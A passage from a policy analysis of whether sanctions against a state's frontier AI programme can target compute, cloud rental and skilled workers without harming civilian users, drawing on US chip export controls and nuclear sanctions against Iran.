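Together, the five account for about 38% of the world's working AI chips. If chips take six months to install rather than three, only about 12 million were running, and the share rises to about half. Many other users share the rest. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves corporate customers of Google's own models as well as firms that run their own software. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta was using about half of its chips to choose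 which advertisements and posts to show. Smaller AI companies, firms that run freely downloadable models, and biology and robotics laboratories use much of the remainder.

AI developers also use part of their own compute to serve ordinary customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference, which served around a billion people, and research and training. Epoch AI's figures, taken from press reports, show that research and training took about 70% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. They also show that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of 60 to 40. Most research compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that the last training run before release took only a small part of the research budget at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers,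 MiniMax and Z.ai.

Public use has grown quickly in both of the leading AI countries. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of American businesses reported using AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Large firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but 32% did when firms are weighted by workforce. These figures aren't comparable with those from early 2025 because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) points out, the Census Bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services" and since November 2025 has asked about any business function. Individuals report more use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) finds that 41% used generative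 AI for work in November 2025.

In China, 602 million people, or 42.8% of the population, used generative AI by December 2025, up 142% in a year, according to official figures reported by the Chinese news site Huanqiu. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) gives 89%, but it surveyed only adults who are online and asked about any AI tool in the past year. Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) lists search, writing, office work and smart devices as common uses. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and lists industry, science, health care and public administration among the areas where they should be used.

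Adoption surveys count users, not the chips they use. A firm whose staff ask a chatbot for help with emails counts as much as one that runs its factory on AI, though the emails need very little compute. The surveys therefore indicate how many people a cut in compute would affect, but not how badly. Users would probably notice a cut soon, because there is little spare capacity. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first part of 2026.

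### What happens when a government moves the chips

A government that wants its frontier programme to survive an embargo can take compute from everyone else. Let the country's total AI compute be 1, let the programme need a share p of it, and let the coalition cut the total by a share c. If the government puts the programme first, the programme keeps whichever is smaller, p or 1 − c. It loses nothing until

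c > 1 − p.

Other users start with 1 − p and absorb the whole cut, so they lose the fraction c / (1 − p) of what they had, until the cut reaches 1 − p and they have nothing left.

| Programme's share of compute (p) | Loss to other users from a 30% cut | Cut at which others have nothing and the programme starts to lose | Cut that halves the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 90% | 95% |
| 30% | 43% | 70% | 85% |
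| 60% | 75% | 40% | 70% |

If a sanctioned programme uses 10% of a country's AI compute and has priority over civilian users, a coalition could remove 90% of that compute without slowing the programme, while every bank, hospital and online shop would lose all of theirs. If the programme uses 60%, any cut beyond 40% slows it down.

Other users lose everything first in both cases, but when p, the programme's share of the computing, is high, there are fewer of them to hurt and the coalition has less to take away before the programme is affected. For each unit of the programme's computing it reaches, the coalition shuts down nine units of other people's computing when p is 10%, and two-thirds of a unit when p is 60%. Hardly anyone else in Iran used the centrifuges, so the equivalent of p was close to 100% and any cut affected the programme at once.

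The calculation assumes that the government can move any chip to the programme, but frontier training needs chips that sit close together on fast networks, so a few dozen in a hospital basement are no use for it. Suppose that only half the country's compute is in sites that the programme could take over, that p is 10%, and that the cut falls evenly. The programme then starts to lose compute after an 80% cut rather than a 90% one. At that point, other users still have about a ninth of what they had, on scattered machines that the programme can't use, so they are only slightly better off than the calculation implies.

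The assumption of strict priority matters more. A government facing angry businesses might protect some of them at the programme's expense, and then a smaller cut would slow the programme. A government willing to defy a coalition over AI seems unlikely to give in to its retailers, but nobody has tested this. The calculation also treats the cut as a fall in working compute. An embargo on new chips does not remove the ones already installed, so it would take time to produce a cut of any size.

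The third step of the argument, that a coalition cannot target compute separately from the rest of the economy, is therefore right if p is small and wrong if p is close to 1.

### How large p is

No government publishes p, and company figures do not give it directly, because a company's share includes the chips that answer its customers' questions. Those customers are the civilians a targeted sanction is supposed to spare. A state programme could stop serving them, but it would still need chips for research and training, which at OpenAI used about half of 1.74 million H100 equivalents, or some 870,000.

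How large a share that is depends on the country. If the United States hosts three-quarters of the world's working AI chips, about 12 million, a programme on the scale of OpenAI's research needs about 7% of them. The five developers in the table are all American, and all their chips, including those used to serve customers, would make up only about half of the US total. So p is low for the United States, and the American economy would lose nearly all its AI services before a programme of that size lost any chips.

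A country with a tenth of the world's chips has about 1.6 million. The same programme would use 54% of them, which is close to the more favourable case in the table above. The figure matters most for China, but it is much less certain there, partly because Epoch AI's table includes no Chinese developers. OpenAI also spends about ten times as much on compute as either of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI. A programme a tenth the size of OpenAI's would need only about 5% of the 1.6 million chips.

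Whether p is nearer 5% or 54% depends on the programme's aim. Developers who follow the leaders can skip many of the experiments the leaders ran, and they are not far behind. The best freely downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. If an agreement had halted everyone else, a state outside it would have nobody to follow once it caught up. To go further, it would have to run the failed experiments itself, and p would rise towards the higher figure. If a coalition only wanted to stop a state from catching up, p would be nearer the lower figure, where an embargo does the most damage to everyone else.

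A small country with 1% of the world's chips has 160,000, and a programme on OpenAI's scale would need more than five times that. To start one, the country would have to import so many chips that suppliers would notice, and refusing to sell it that many would do little harm to its other firms. The countries that Finke assumes would stay outside an agreement are closer to this case, so for them the claim that AI can't be sanctioned narrowly looks weak, at least for chips.

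All these numbers describe the end of 2025, and they are changing. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. That would make AI chips more like centrifuges only if the extra compute went to research. If most of it served customers, the leading companies would dominate the market, but p would hardly change.

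### The case for compute as a separable input

Many researchers think compute is the easiest part of AI to control, and have compared it with uranium for that reason. Sastry and colleagues set out the standard version of this argument in 2024. They compare compute with the other inputs to AI development (data, algorithms and skilled people) and find that only compute scores high on four properties.

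- It is detectable. A data centre for frontier training typically draws more than 100 megawatts, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 of that size existed in 2023.
- It is excludable. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm, but a chip is in one place, and whoever holds it can stop others from using it, if necessary by pulling out the cable.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and add up their performance, which they can't do with talent.
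- Its supply is concentrated, in design as well as in manufacturing. One American company designs most data-centre AI chips.

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare AI computing with uranium enrichment, likening a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Miners and processors turn ore into uranium that a plant can enrich, and factories turn raw materials into chips that a developer can use for training. Both processes are long, expensive and open to monitoring, and their results can be quantified. Sastry and colleagues find it encouraging that governments have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades. They think compute is easier to govern in one respect, because some steps in making an AI chip have a single supplier, while between 6 and 59 companies make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list.

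Belfield, one of the same group of researchers, takes the comparison further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He expects that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100 equivalents and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Very few companies could pay for that, so regulators would need to watch only five to ten. He says the case weakens if developers learn to train across many scattered sites, or if better algorithms make large runs unnecessary. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the same properties, but it cites the 2024 paper for them, so it adds little independent support.

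The strongest point on this side is that few chips are involved. The world's manufacturers sell about a trillion semiconductors a year, for cars, phones, washing machines and other products. All the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100 equivalents. An embargo on data-centre AI chips would leave a country's phones, payroll systems and traffic lights working. BIS has written rules on this basis. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside its main control unless they reach a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The agency told companies that it would not treat a telecommunications router or a DNA sequencer as a controlled computer, even if it contained a controlled chip. Critics who say that limits on AI chips would reach every person and industry overstate the effect if they mean computing in general.

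BIS was stricter about general-purpose computers. It refused a company's request to exempt civilian machines that contain a single controlled chip, because buyers could then have obtained the chips by buying the machines. The exemptions work for products with one fixed job, but data-centre servers have no fixed job, and they run both the frontier programme and the AI services that businesses use.

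The four properties are reasons to think that suppliers could find, count and withhold compute, but not that civilians could do without it. Sastry and colleagues themselves note that enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a highly capable AI model. The equipment differs in the same way, since a coalition that keeps a centrifuge out of a country blocks uranium enrichment, while one that keeps out an AI chip could be blocking almost any use. Hickey rates compute as easier to tell apart than data or algorithms, but still calls it "a coarse tool" because restrictions on it will often reduce civilian and military capacity together.

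Sastry and colleagues were mainly writing about governments that regulate companies on their own territory, where officials can let a data centre run but forbid one kind of work inside it, so none of this makes them wrong. They also recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone.

### Whether a visible site is easy to cut off

Frontier compute is concentrated in a few very large sites. SpaceXAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, held about 550,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 470,000, from some 700,000 of Amazon's own chips, and served mainly or only Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Memphis and the Indiana campus each had around 3% of the world's working AI compute. If a defiant government built a similar site, satellites would detect it.

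Finding the data centre would help a coalition in some ways. Analysts could estimate the size of the programme from the buildings and power lines, which would give them a rough value for p. Suppliers could refuse to deliver to the site or repair its equipment. But only the holder of a chip can exclude others from using it. That is the supplier before the sale and the state that refused to sign afterwards. The state also powers the site from its own grid, so the coalition cannot cut off the electricity. Western governments knew for years where Iran's main enrichment plants were, but sanctions did not close them.

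A site can also be switched from one use to another. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic, a competitor. A government could likewise use a decree to reassign a data centre that had been serving banks. If the coalition blacklists the programme's own site, the government can move the work to a site that is not on the list, and the banks lose their chips as the calculation above describes.

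Many large sites also mix frontier AI work with ordinary business from the start. Google runs its frontier research, advertising and cloud services on the same fleet of chips. Epoch AI's researchers say they can't cleanly separate frontier work at Google and Meta from the companies' core business, even with power figures, financial filings and plenty of time. Their estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. A customs officer with only a purchase order would find the separation harder still. To be sure of cutting off a frontier programme's computing power, a coalition would have to blacklist the company that owns the fleet, which would also cut off every business that rents from it.

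A dedicated site in a country with few other chips is the easiest to sanction. The coalition can see the site and refuse to supply it, and the country has few other data centres to make up the loss. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even then, a developer can get round controls that track hardware by renting data-centre capacity in another country.

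## Restricting cloud customers and skilled workers

A programme that can't import processors can use a cloud provider's in another country, so that only data crosses the border. To stop this, a coalition has to restrict customers instead of goods. It also has to restrict engineers and students if it wants to keep know-how from the programme. Customs officers can identify a controlled chip by its part number, but officials have to judge people and companies by names, owners, addresses and nationalities, which are only rough signs of what someone will do with computing power or knowledge.

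### How renting works

Several companies usually stand between a chip and the person using it. Nvidia designs the processor, and a manufacturer such as Dell or Supermicro builds it into a server. A cloud operator buys the servers and installs them in a data centre, often one owned by another company. The operator then sells computing by the hour to the final user or to a reseller.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-east Asia, including some in Malaysia. US officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Diverting the chips would have broken the export rules, but renting out remote access to them would not, on the usual reading of the law.

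The law treated buying and renting chips differently because American export rules were written for things that move, such as goods, software and technical know-how. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, and it took the same position in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia without either side needing a licence.

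A cloud operator always knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer rents and for how long. What else it knows depends on the service. If it sells access to a finished model, it runs the model itself and can read the users' questions. If it sells a managed training service, it knows that the customer is training something and roughly how big the job is. Large AI developers mostly rent whole machines and run their own software on them, so the operator sees little of their work beyond electricity use and network traffic.

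Electricity use and network traffic offer clues about whether a cloud customer is training a model or serving users. A training run keeps many chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while chips that answer the public's questions are busier by day than by night. But many ordinary firms train models, and to find out what kind of model a customer is training, the operator would have to look inside the customer's software. Contracts, privacy law and encryption often prevent that.

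Even so, a coalition has more power over rented chips than over chips already sold. Installed chips can keep running for years after an embargo on new ones, whereas a cloud operator can cut off a customer the same day. The operator can also monitor customers after they sign up, and proposals for supervised hosting rely on this. However, it is hard to decide which customers to cut off.

### The rule of November 2026

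The United States tried to decide this in November 2026. BIS announced a rule on 16 November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI, because an executive order has told federal agencies to use the new term.)

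The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the government published it in its official journal, the Federal Register (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Data centres already serving affected customers have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, also wrote that the rule would take effect on publication, but ABC News reported that it took effect immediately.

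BIS attached a new condition to advanced chips rather than redefining renting as an export. Anyone who sends these chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so it covers a Chinese carmaker's German subsidiary. In US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

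The rule also covers indirect access. If a Malaysian operator rents to a reseller in Singapore, which rents to a laboratory in Beijing, the operator's chips need a licence. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories therefore have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, including owners who act through other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security had introduced a milder version in January 2026, requiring buyers of some chips to check their own customers for unauthorised remote access.

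The condition also applies after the chips are delivered. An operator that bought them to serve local banks would need a licence to start renting them to Chinese companies a year later, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS decides applications case by case.

#### The threshold

A volume of computing counts as significant if its total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12 million. An earlier rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have given many countries an allowance of 790 million TPP, usually estimated at about 50,000 high-end chips. By the same conversion, 12 million TPP is about 760 chips. Chips in separate buildings count together if the operator links them over a network and runs them as one system.

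For a frontier programme, 760 chips is very few. OpenAI's research and training use the equivalent of 870,000 H100s, more than a thousand times as many. The 2025 framework would have controlled some models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Running constantly at their theoretical top speed, chips totalling 12 million TPP perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a customer at that threshold would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

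A higher limit would have been easy to evade, because a programme can split its order among several operators. If the limit were 50,000 chips, a programme on OpenAI's scale could stay under it by using 18 unconnected operators. With a limit of 760 chips, it would need more than 1,100.

A low limit would restrict companies that are not trying to build frontier AI. A firm that trains driver-assistance software or searches for new drugs could easily want a thousand chips. BIS's wording may widen the rule further, since it refers to computing supplied to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another. If officials add together all of a data centre's Chinese customers, a hundred small firms renting one eight-chip server each would exceed the limit.

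#### Five more countries

Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. They don't need one for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States if they meet the reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore expand a data centre in Malaysia on easier terms than a Malaysian telecoms company can build one. Exporters also need a licence to sell AI servers to a bank in Jakarta, even if nobody has accused the bank of wrongdoing.

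A rule intended to stop Chinese firms from renting chips has also restricted buyers in five other countries. A licence requirement is milder than a ban, and the harm depends on how quickly BIS issues licences and how many it refuses. But a coalition acting against one state would face the same pressure to widen its rules, because that state's companies can rent chips in any country that allows it.

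The rule does not cover data centres in the United States because it applies only to exports and to transfers within or between foreign countries. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. ABC News reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This gap would be the easiest for a coalition to close because the data centres would be on its own territory.

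### The exemption for recommender systems

One part of the rule depends on how customers use the chips. Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show each user, are one of the largest civilian uses of AI chips, and they don't need a licence. BIS gives online shops and social media companies as examples and says that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

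However, it spares only that one. A Chinese bank that checks payments for fraud, or a hospital group that reads scans, needs a licence once it rents more than the threshold. BIS also says it wants to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models. Running a model includes using it to answer an office worker's questions about a spreadsheet, so most of the ordinary business use described in the previous section is restricted.

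A customer might also claim to be training a recommender system while training a language model. Many recommender systems now use transformers, as language models do, so an operator watching electricity and network traffic would struggle to tell the two apart. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops leading language models. Such a company could rent chips for its video feed and train a language model on them when fewer people were using the feed. That would break the rule, but the operator might never find out. An implausibly large order would arouse suspicion, but a company that needs as many chips for recommendations as Meta does could truthfully ask for a great many.

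The exemption would weaken an embargo even if every customer were honest. A defiant government could take over its country's data centres for a frontier programme, and the shops and social networks it displaced could move their recommender systems to chips rented from the coalition abroad. Those chips would free the same amount of computing at home. If the country had 1.6 million H100 equivalents and its companies moved work that needed 300,000 of them, the programme would gain about a third of the computing that OpenAI used for research and training.

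Companies couldn't move all their computing to rented chips abroad. A recommender system has to answer within a fraction of a second, which is harder from far away, and privacy law may require users' records to stay in the country. Training is easier to move. Renting abroad would protect many of the businesses that a chip embargo hurts, but the more of them it protected, the less the government would lose by giving its own chips to the programme.

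### Companies that cut off more than the law requires

An operator earns little from most customers, but serving a prohibited one can lead to a large fine. The maximum civil fine for breaking US export rules or sanctions is about $375,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. If a customer brings in $5,000 of profit a year, the operator expects to lose money once it puts the chance of a $375,000 fine above 1.3%. Properly investigating the customer's owners could cost more than $5,000. The operator may therefore refuse a customer it thinks is almost certainly innocent, which sanctions specialists call overcompliance.

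In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people it had linked to Iran and other embargoed places, partly through the IP addresses they had used. Some of these people lived in Canada or Europe and had only visited Iran. Slack apologised and restored accounts it had closed by mistake.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, restricted its users in Iran, Syria and Crimea in July 2019. Users, including programmers with no connection to Iran's nuclear programme, lost access to their private projects and paid services without warning, though they could still use public projects. Nat Friedman, the chief executive, said that US trade law left the company no choice and that it had restricted users based on their location, not their nationality. The restrictions were broad mostly because the United States had sanctioned nearly all trade with Iran, so they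 were only partly overcompliance. GitHub spent about two years seeking a licence from the US government and restored full service in Iran in January 2021.

The breadth of the law is a weaker explanation for Microsoft's treatment of Nayara Energy, a large Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara in July 2025, but India and the United States did not. Within days Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, whose staff lost access to their email, messaging software and company data. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. Microsoft does business in Europe and may have believed that European law required the suspension. A student or a small firm usually can't afford to sue.

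Chip suppliers have been similarly cautious since the November 2026 rule. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers that contain its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, although the rule only requires a licence. Stopping shipments to buyers who lack a required licence is ordinary compliance, but also stopping deliveries to American operators, who don't need one, would be overcompliance.

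Nayara's case, which involved email and not AI, suggests that companies would cut off some innocent customers under any sanction. The problem is worse in cloud computing, because an operator that can't see what customers do with rented machines has no easy way to tell which ones are innocent. A maker of centrifuge parts, by contrast, sells to a handful of industries and can more easily ask why a new buyer wants them.

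### Listing scientists by name

Asset freezes and travel bans on named people are about as narrow as sanctions can be. The UN Security Council used them against Iran's nuclear programme. Resolution 1737 banned nuclear goods and also listed 12 people, including the head of the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and the manager of centrifuge valve production. By 2012 the Council had raised the total to 43, including people from the missile programme and the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological army. Governments had to freeze these people's assets and, after the Council tightened the terms, refuse them entry.

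Listing did little to stop the scientists from working, because they worked for the government that the sanctions were meant to constrain. The Council listed the physicist Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani in March 2007, and four years later he became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation. A listing can keep a scientist from attending foreign conferences, holding money abroad or buying equipment in his own name, but it can't keep him from working in Tehran.

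An enrichment programme needs so few specialists that a sanctions list could at least cover the most important ones. Urenco, which runs enrichment plants in four countries, employs roughly 2,000 people, few of whom could design a centrifuge. Governments keep the designs secret, and much of the skill comes only from practice, so a single person can matter a great deal. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor. Pakistan built its enrichment programme on them, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

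A frontier AI programme doesn't necessarily employ more people than a nuclear programme, but it has a larger supply of replacements. The Chinese developer DeepSeek credited about 200 people in the paper on its R1 model in January 2025, few enough to put on a sanctions list. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of frontier researchers. Many more engineers train and run models for banks, retailers and advertising companies, using much the same software and methods. A government may need years to train a replacement for an experienced centrifuge designer, but it can recruit a replacement AI engineer from an advertising company, though probably not one who has managed a training run on tens of thousands of chips.

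### From names to nationalities

Officials can list only people they have already identified. They don't know which student will join the programme next year, or which employee of an ordinary software firm the government will reassign. To reach those people, officials need a general trait such as nationality, which every passport records.

This happened first with nuclear technology. Resolution 1737 named 12 people and also called on governments to prevent the specialised teaching or training of Iranian nationals in subjects that would help the restricted nuclear work. The Netherlands, where Urenco has a plant, responded in 2008 by barring Iranians from certain courses and nuclear sites unless they obtained an exemption. Iranians living in the country challenged the measure in court, and the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that it was unlawful discrimination. That same year the US Congress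 told officials to refuse visas to Iranians who wanted to study for a career in Iran's nuclear or energy industries, including oil, so the law also kept out petroleum engineers.

A nationality rule aimed at uranium enrichment affects only a few university subjects. Computer science, statistics and electrical engineering prepare people to work in a frontier AI laboratory, but also to write payroll software and design phones.

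A US presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, a policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Kahn works, estimated that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started graduate courses in science and engineering each year. The rule is narrower than a ban on all Chinese students because it depends on past institutions as well as nationality. But it still goes by where people have studied, so it bars graduates of a listed university whether they plan to work on washing machines or missiles.

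#### Restricting the coalition's own people

A government has far more authority over its own citizens than over foreigners abroad. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* required "US persons" to obtain a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as anyone in the United States. The rule applied even if the work involved no American goods.

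The rule was aimed fairly narrowly at factories that made chips beyond set technical limits, but its first effects were wider. The Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing chips, told its American employees to stop serving any customers in China while it worked out which factories the rule covered. Dozens of senior executives at Chinese chip companies were American citizens, and they had to find out whether they could keep their jobs without giving up their citizenship. BIS soon explained that the rule didn't cover clerical work, and in October 2023 it exempted most Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or allied countries.

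A coalition could impose a similar ban on working for a named AI programme, with little harm to anyone else. This is probably the best example of a narrow measure on people. Its effect would depend on how many foreigners the programme employs. Chinese chip factories relied on foreign engineers to install and maintain foreign machines, but DeepSeek has hired mostly in China, and more than half of the authors on its papers appear to have studied and worked only there. A ban would do more damage to a programme in a country with fewer trained researchers.

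US controls on sharing know-how at home raise a different difficulty, because they depend on an employee's nationality, whatever the employee's job or conduct. An employer that shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California is treated as having exported it to the employee's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the employer may need a licence for it. US permanent residents and people with asylum don't count as foreign.

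When BIS created its new regional licence requirement for AI chips in 2022, it excluded deemed exports. Including them would have disrupted American laboratories, which employ many foreigners. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, found that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, about the same share as had earned them in the United States. A strict nationality rule would therefore harm the coalition's own industry as well as the foreign programme.

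#### Keeping people in or drawing them out

China has also limited the movement of its AI specialists. In 2025, newspapers reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand over their passports. The officials reportedly feared that travellers would disclose secrets or come under pressure from foreign governments.

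A foreign travel ban on experts would not much trouble a government that fears losing them, since the ban also keeps them at home. Travel bans and visa refusals can embarrass a ruler or stop his family from travelling, which may be useful for coercion, but they are a poor way to deny a programme its staff. A coalition with that aim would do better to offer the experts visas and jobs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia did something similar by founding a centre in Moscow to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research. Such offers harm no civilians, but people can accept them only if their government lets them leave or lets outsiders employ them.

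### Published research and downloadable models

Measures against named people, companies or nationalities cannot block access to know-how that is already public. Researchers have published most of the basic methods of modern AI, including the transformer in 2017, and US export rules generally don't apply to published information. The same is true of models whose developers release the weights. Anyone can download, adapt and run these models without the developer's help.

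BIS accepted this limit when it tried to control models. Its 2025 framework required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models, but only if their developers had kept the weights closed. Requiring licences for weights that thousands of people had already downloaded would have achieved little. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights.

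A lot of knowledge about uranium enrichment is public too, and a physics student can learn how a centrifuge works from a textbook. But to enrich uranium, the student would have to obtain rotors, bearings and vacuum pumps, build thousands of centrifuges and keep them spinning. Someone who downloads an AI model gets a finished product without having to do the research or training behind it. They still need chips to run it, so a coalition that can't recall the model can make it harder to use on a large scale by restricting chips, though this would also burden civilian users, as the previous section described.

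A coalition could stop new knowledge from spreading only by restricting its own researchers. American law does this for nuclear weapons and the production of bomb material. It treats the details as secret from the moment someone works them out, even someone who has never worked for the government. An equivalent law for AI would apply to university departments, volunteer software projects and companies with no connection to the state under sanctions. That state's programme would still have everything published before the law took effect, including downloadable models not far behind the best closed ones.

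## How US chip controls widened and narrowed, 2022 to 2026

The American effort to keep AI chips from China is the closest thing to a test of the argument's last step, that restrictions on shared goods must grow into broad economic warfare. The comparison is loose, because the United States has written most of the rules alone and wants to stay ahead of China's AI industry, whereas a treaty coalition would want to stop one programme. Still, BIS has rewritten its chip rules at least once a year since October 2022, and the revisions show how evasion, diplomacy and lobbying change a restriction that began fairly narrow.

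| Date | What BIS did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send the fastest AI chips to China | Starting point |
| October 2023 | Changed the speed test, and added more countries and Chinese-owned companies abroad | Wider |
| December 2024 | Added fast memory chips and more goods made abroad with American technology | Wider |
| January 2025 | Wrote a worldwide licensing rule with national allowances | Wider |
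| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the worldwide rule | Narrower |
| September 2025 | Extended its blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms own | Wider, then suspended after six weeks |
| January 2026 | Opened some chip sales to China to case-by-case review | Narrower |
| November 2026 | Restricted renting to Chinese companies and sales to five more countries, and repealed most of the worldwide rule | Mostly wider |

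### Chips designed to fit under the limit

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had its data exchange slowed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

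BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, so a chip's speed alone could make it subject to control. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the package as closing loopholes in the 2022 rules and reports that officials expected to update the rules at least annually. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400, half the limit. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too.

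AI's civilian uses explain why the rule grew. Each revision extended the limit to weaker chips, which were closer to ordinary business use. The H20 calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is much better suited to answering users' questions than to training a frontier model. Nvidia kept redesigning its chips to stay under the limit because Chinese companies were spending billions of dollars a year on its products. No manufacturer redesigns a uranium centrifuge to fall below an export threshold, because there is no civilian market for it.

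### Chips that travel through third countries

A rule that covers only China is easy to avoid by shipping to a neighbouring country, so in October 2023 BIS required licences for many other countries, including Russia, most of the Gulf states and much of Central Asia. In January 2025 its worldwide rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusal, and everyone else, including Poland and Switzerland, would be held to the allowance of about 50,000 chips per country.

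The worldwide rule had an exception for small buyers. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts the limit at 26.9 million TPP a year for any one recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. A university or a mid-sized bank would seldom need more. The allowances would have affected national AI projects and cloud companies and, through those companies, their customers.

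The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also made chip factories responsible for checking who ordered their products. A few months earlier, analysts had found silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside AI processors sold by Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC was not allowed to supply. An intermediary had placed the order. The rule requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips, unless they can show otherwise or the designer is on an approved list. That puts a burden of proof on designers of ordinary processors. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule left some designers with fewer ways to meet it, depending on where they or their parent companies are headquartered.

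Smugglers can route AI chips through third countries because data centres all over the world buy them for legitimate reasons. A smuggled shipment of AI servers arriving in Malaysia looks like a legal one, whereas a shipment of centrifuges would stand out.

### Subsidiaries and affiliates

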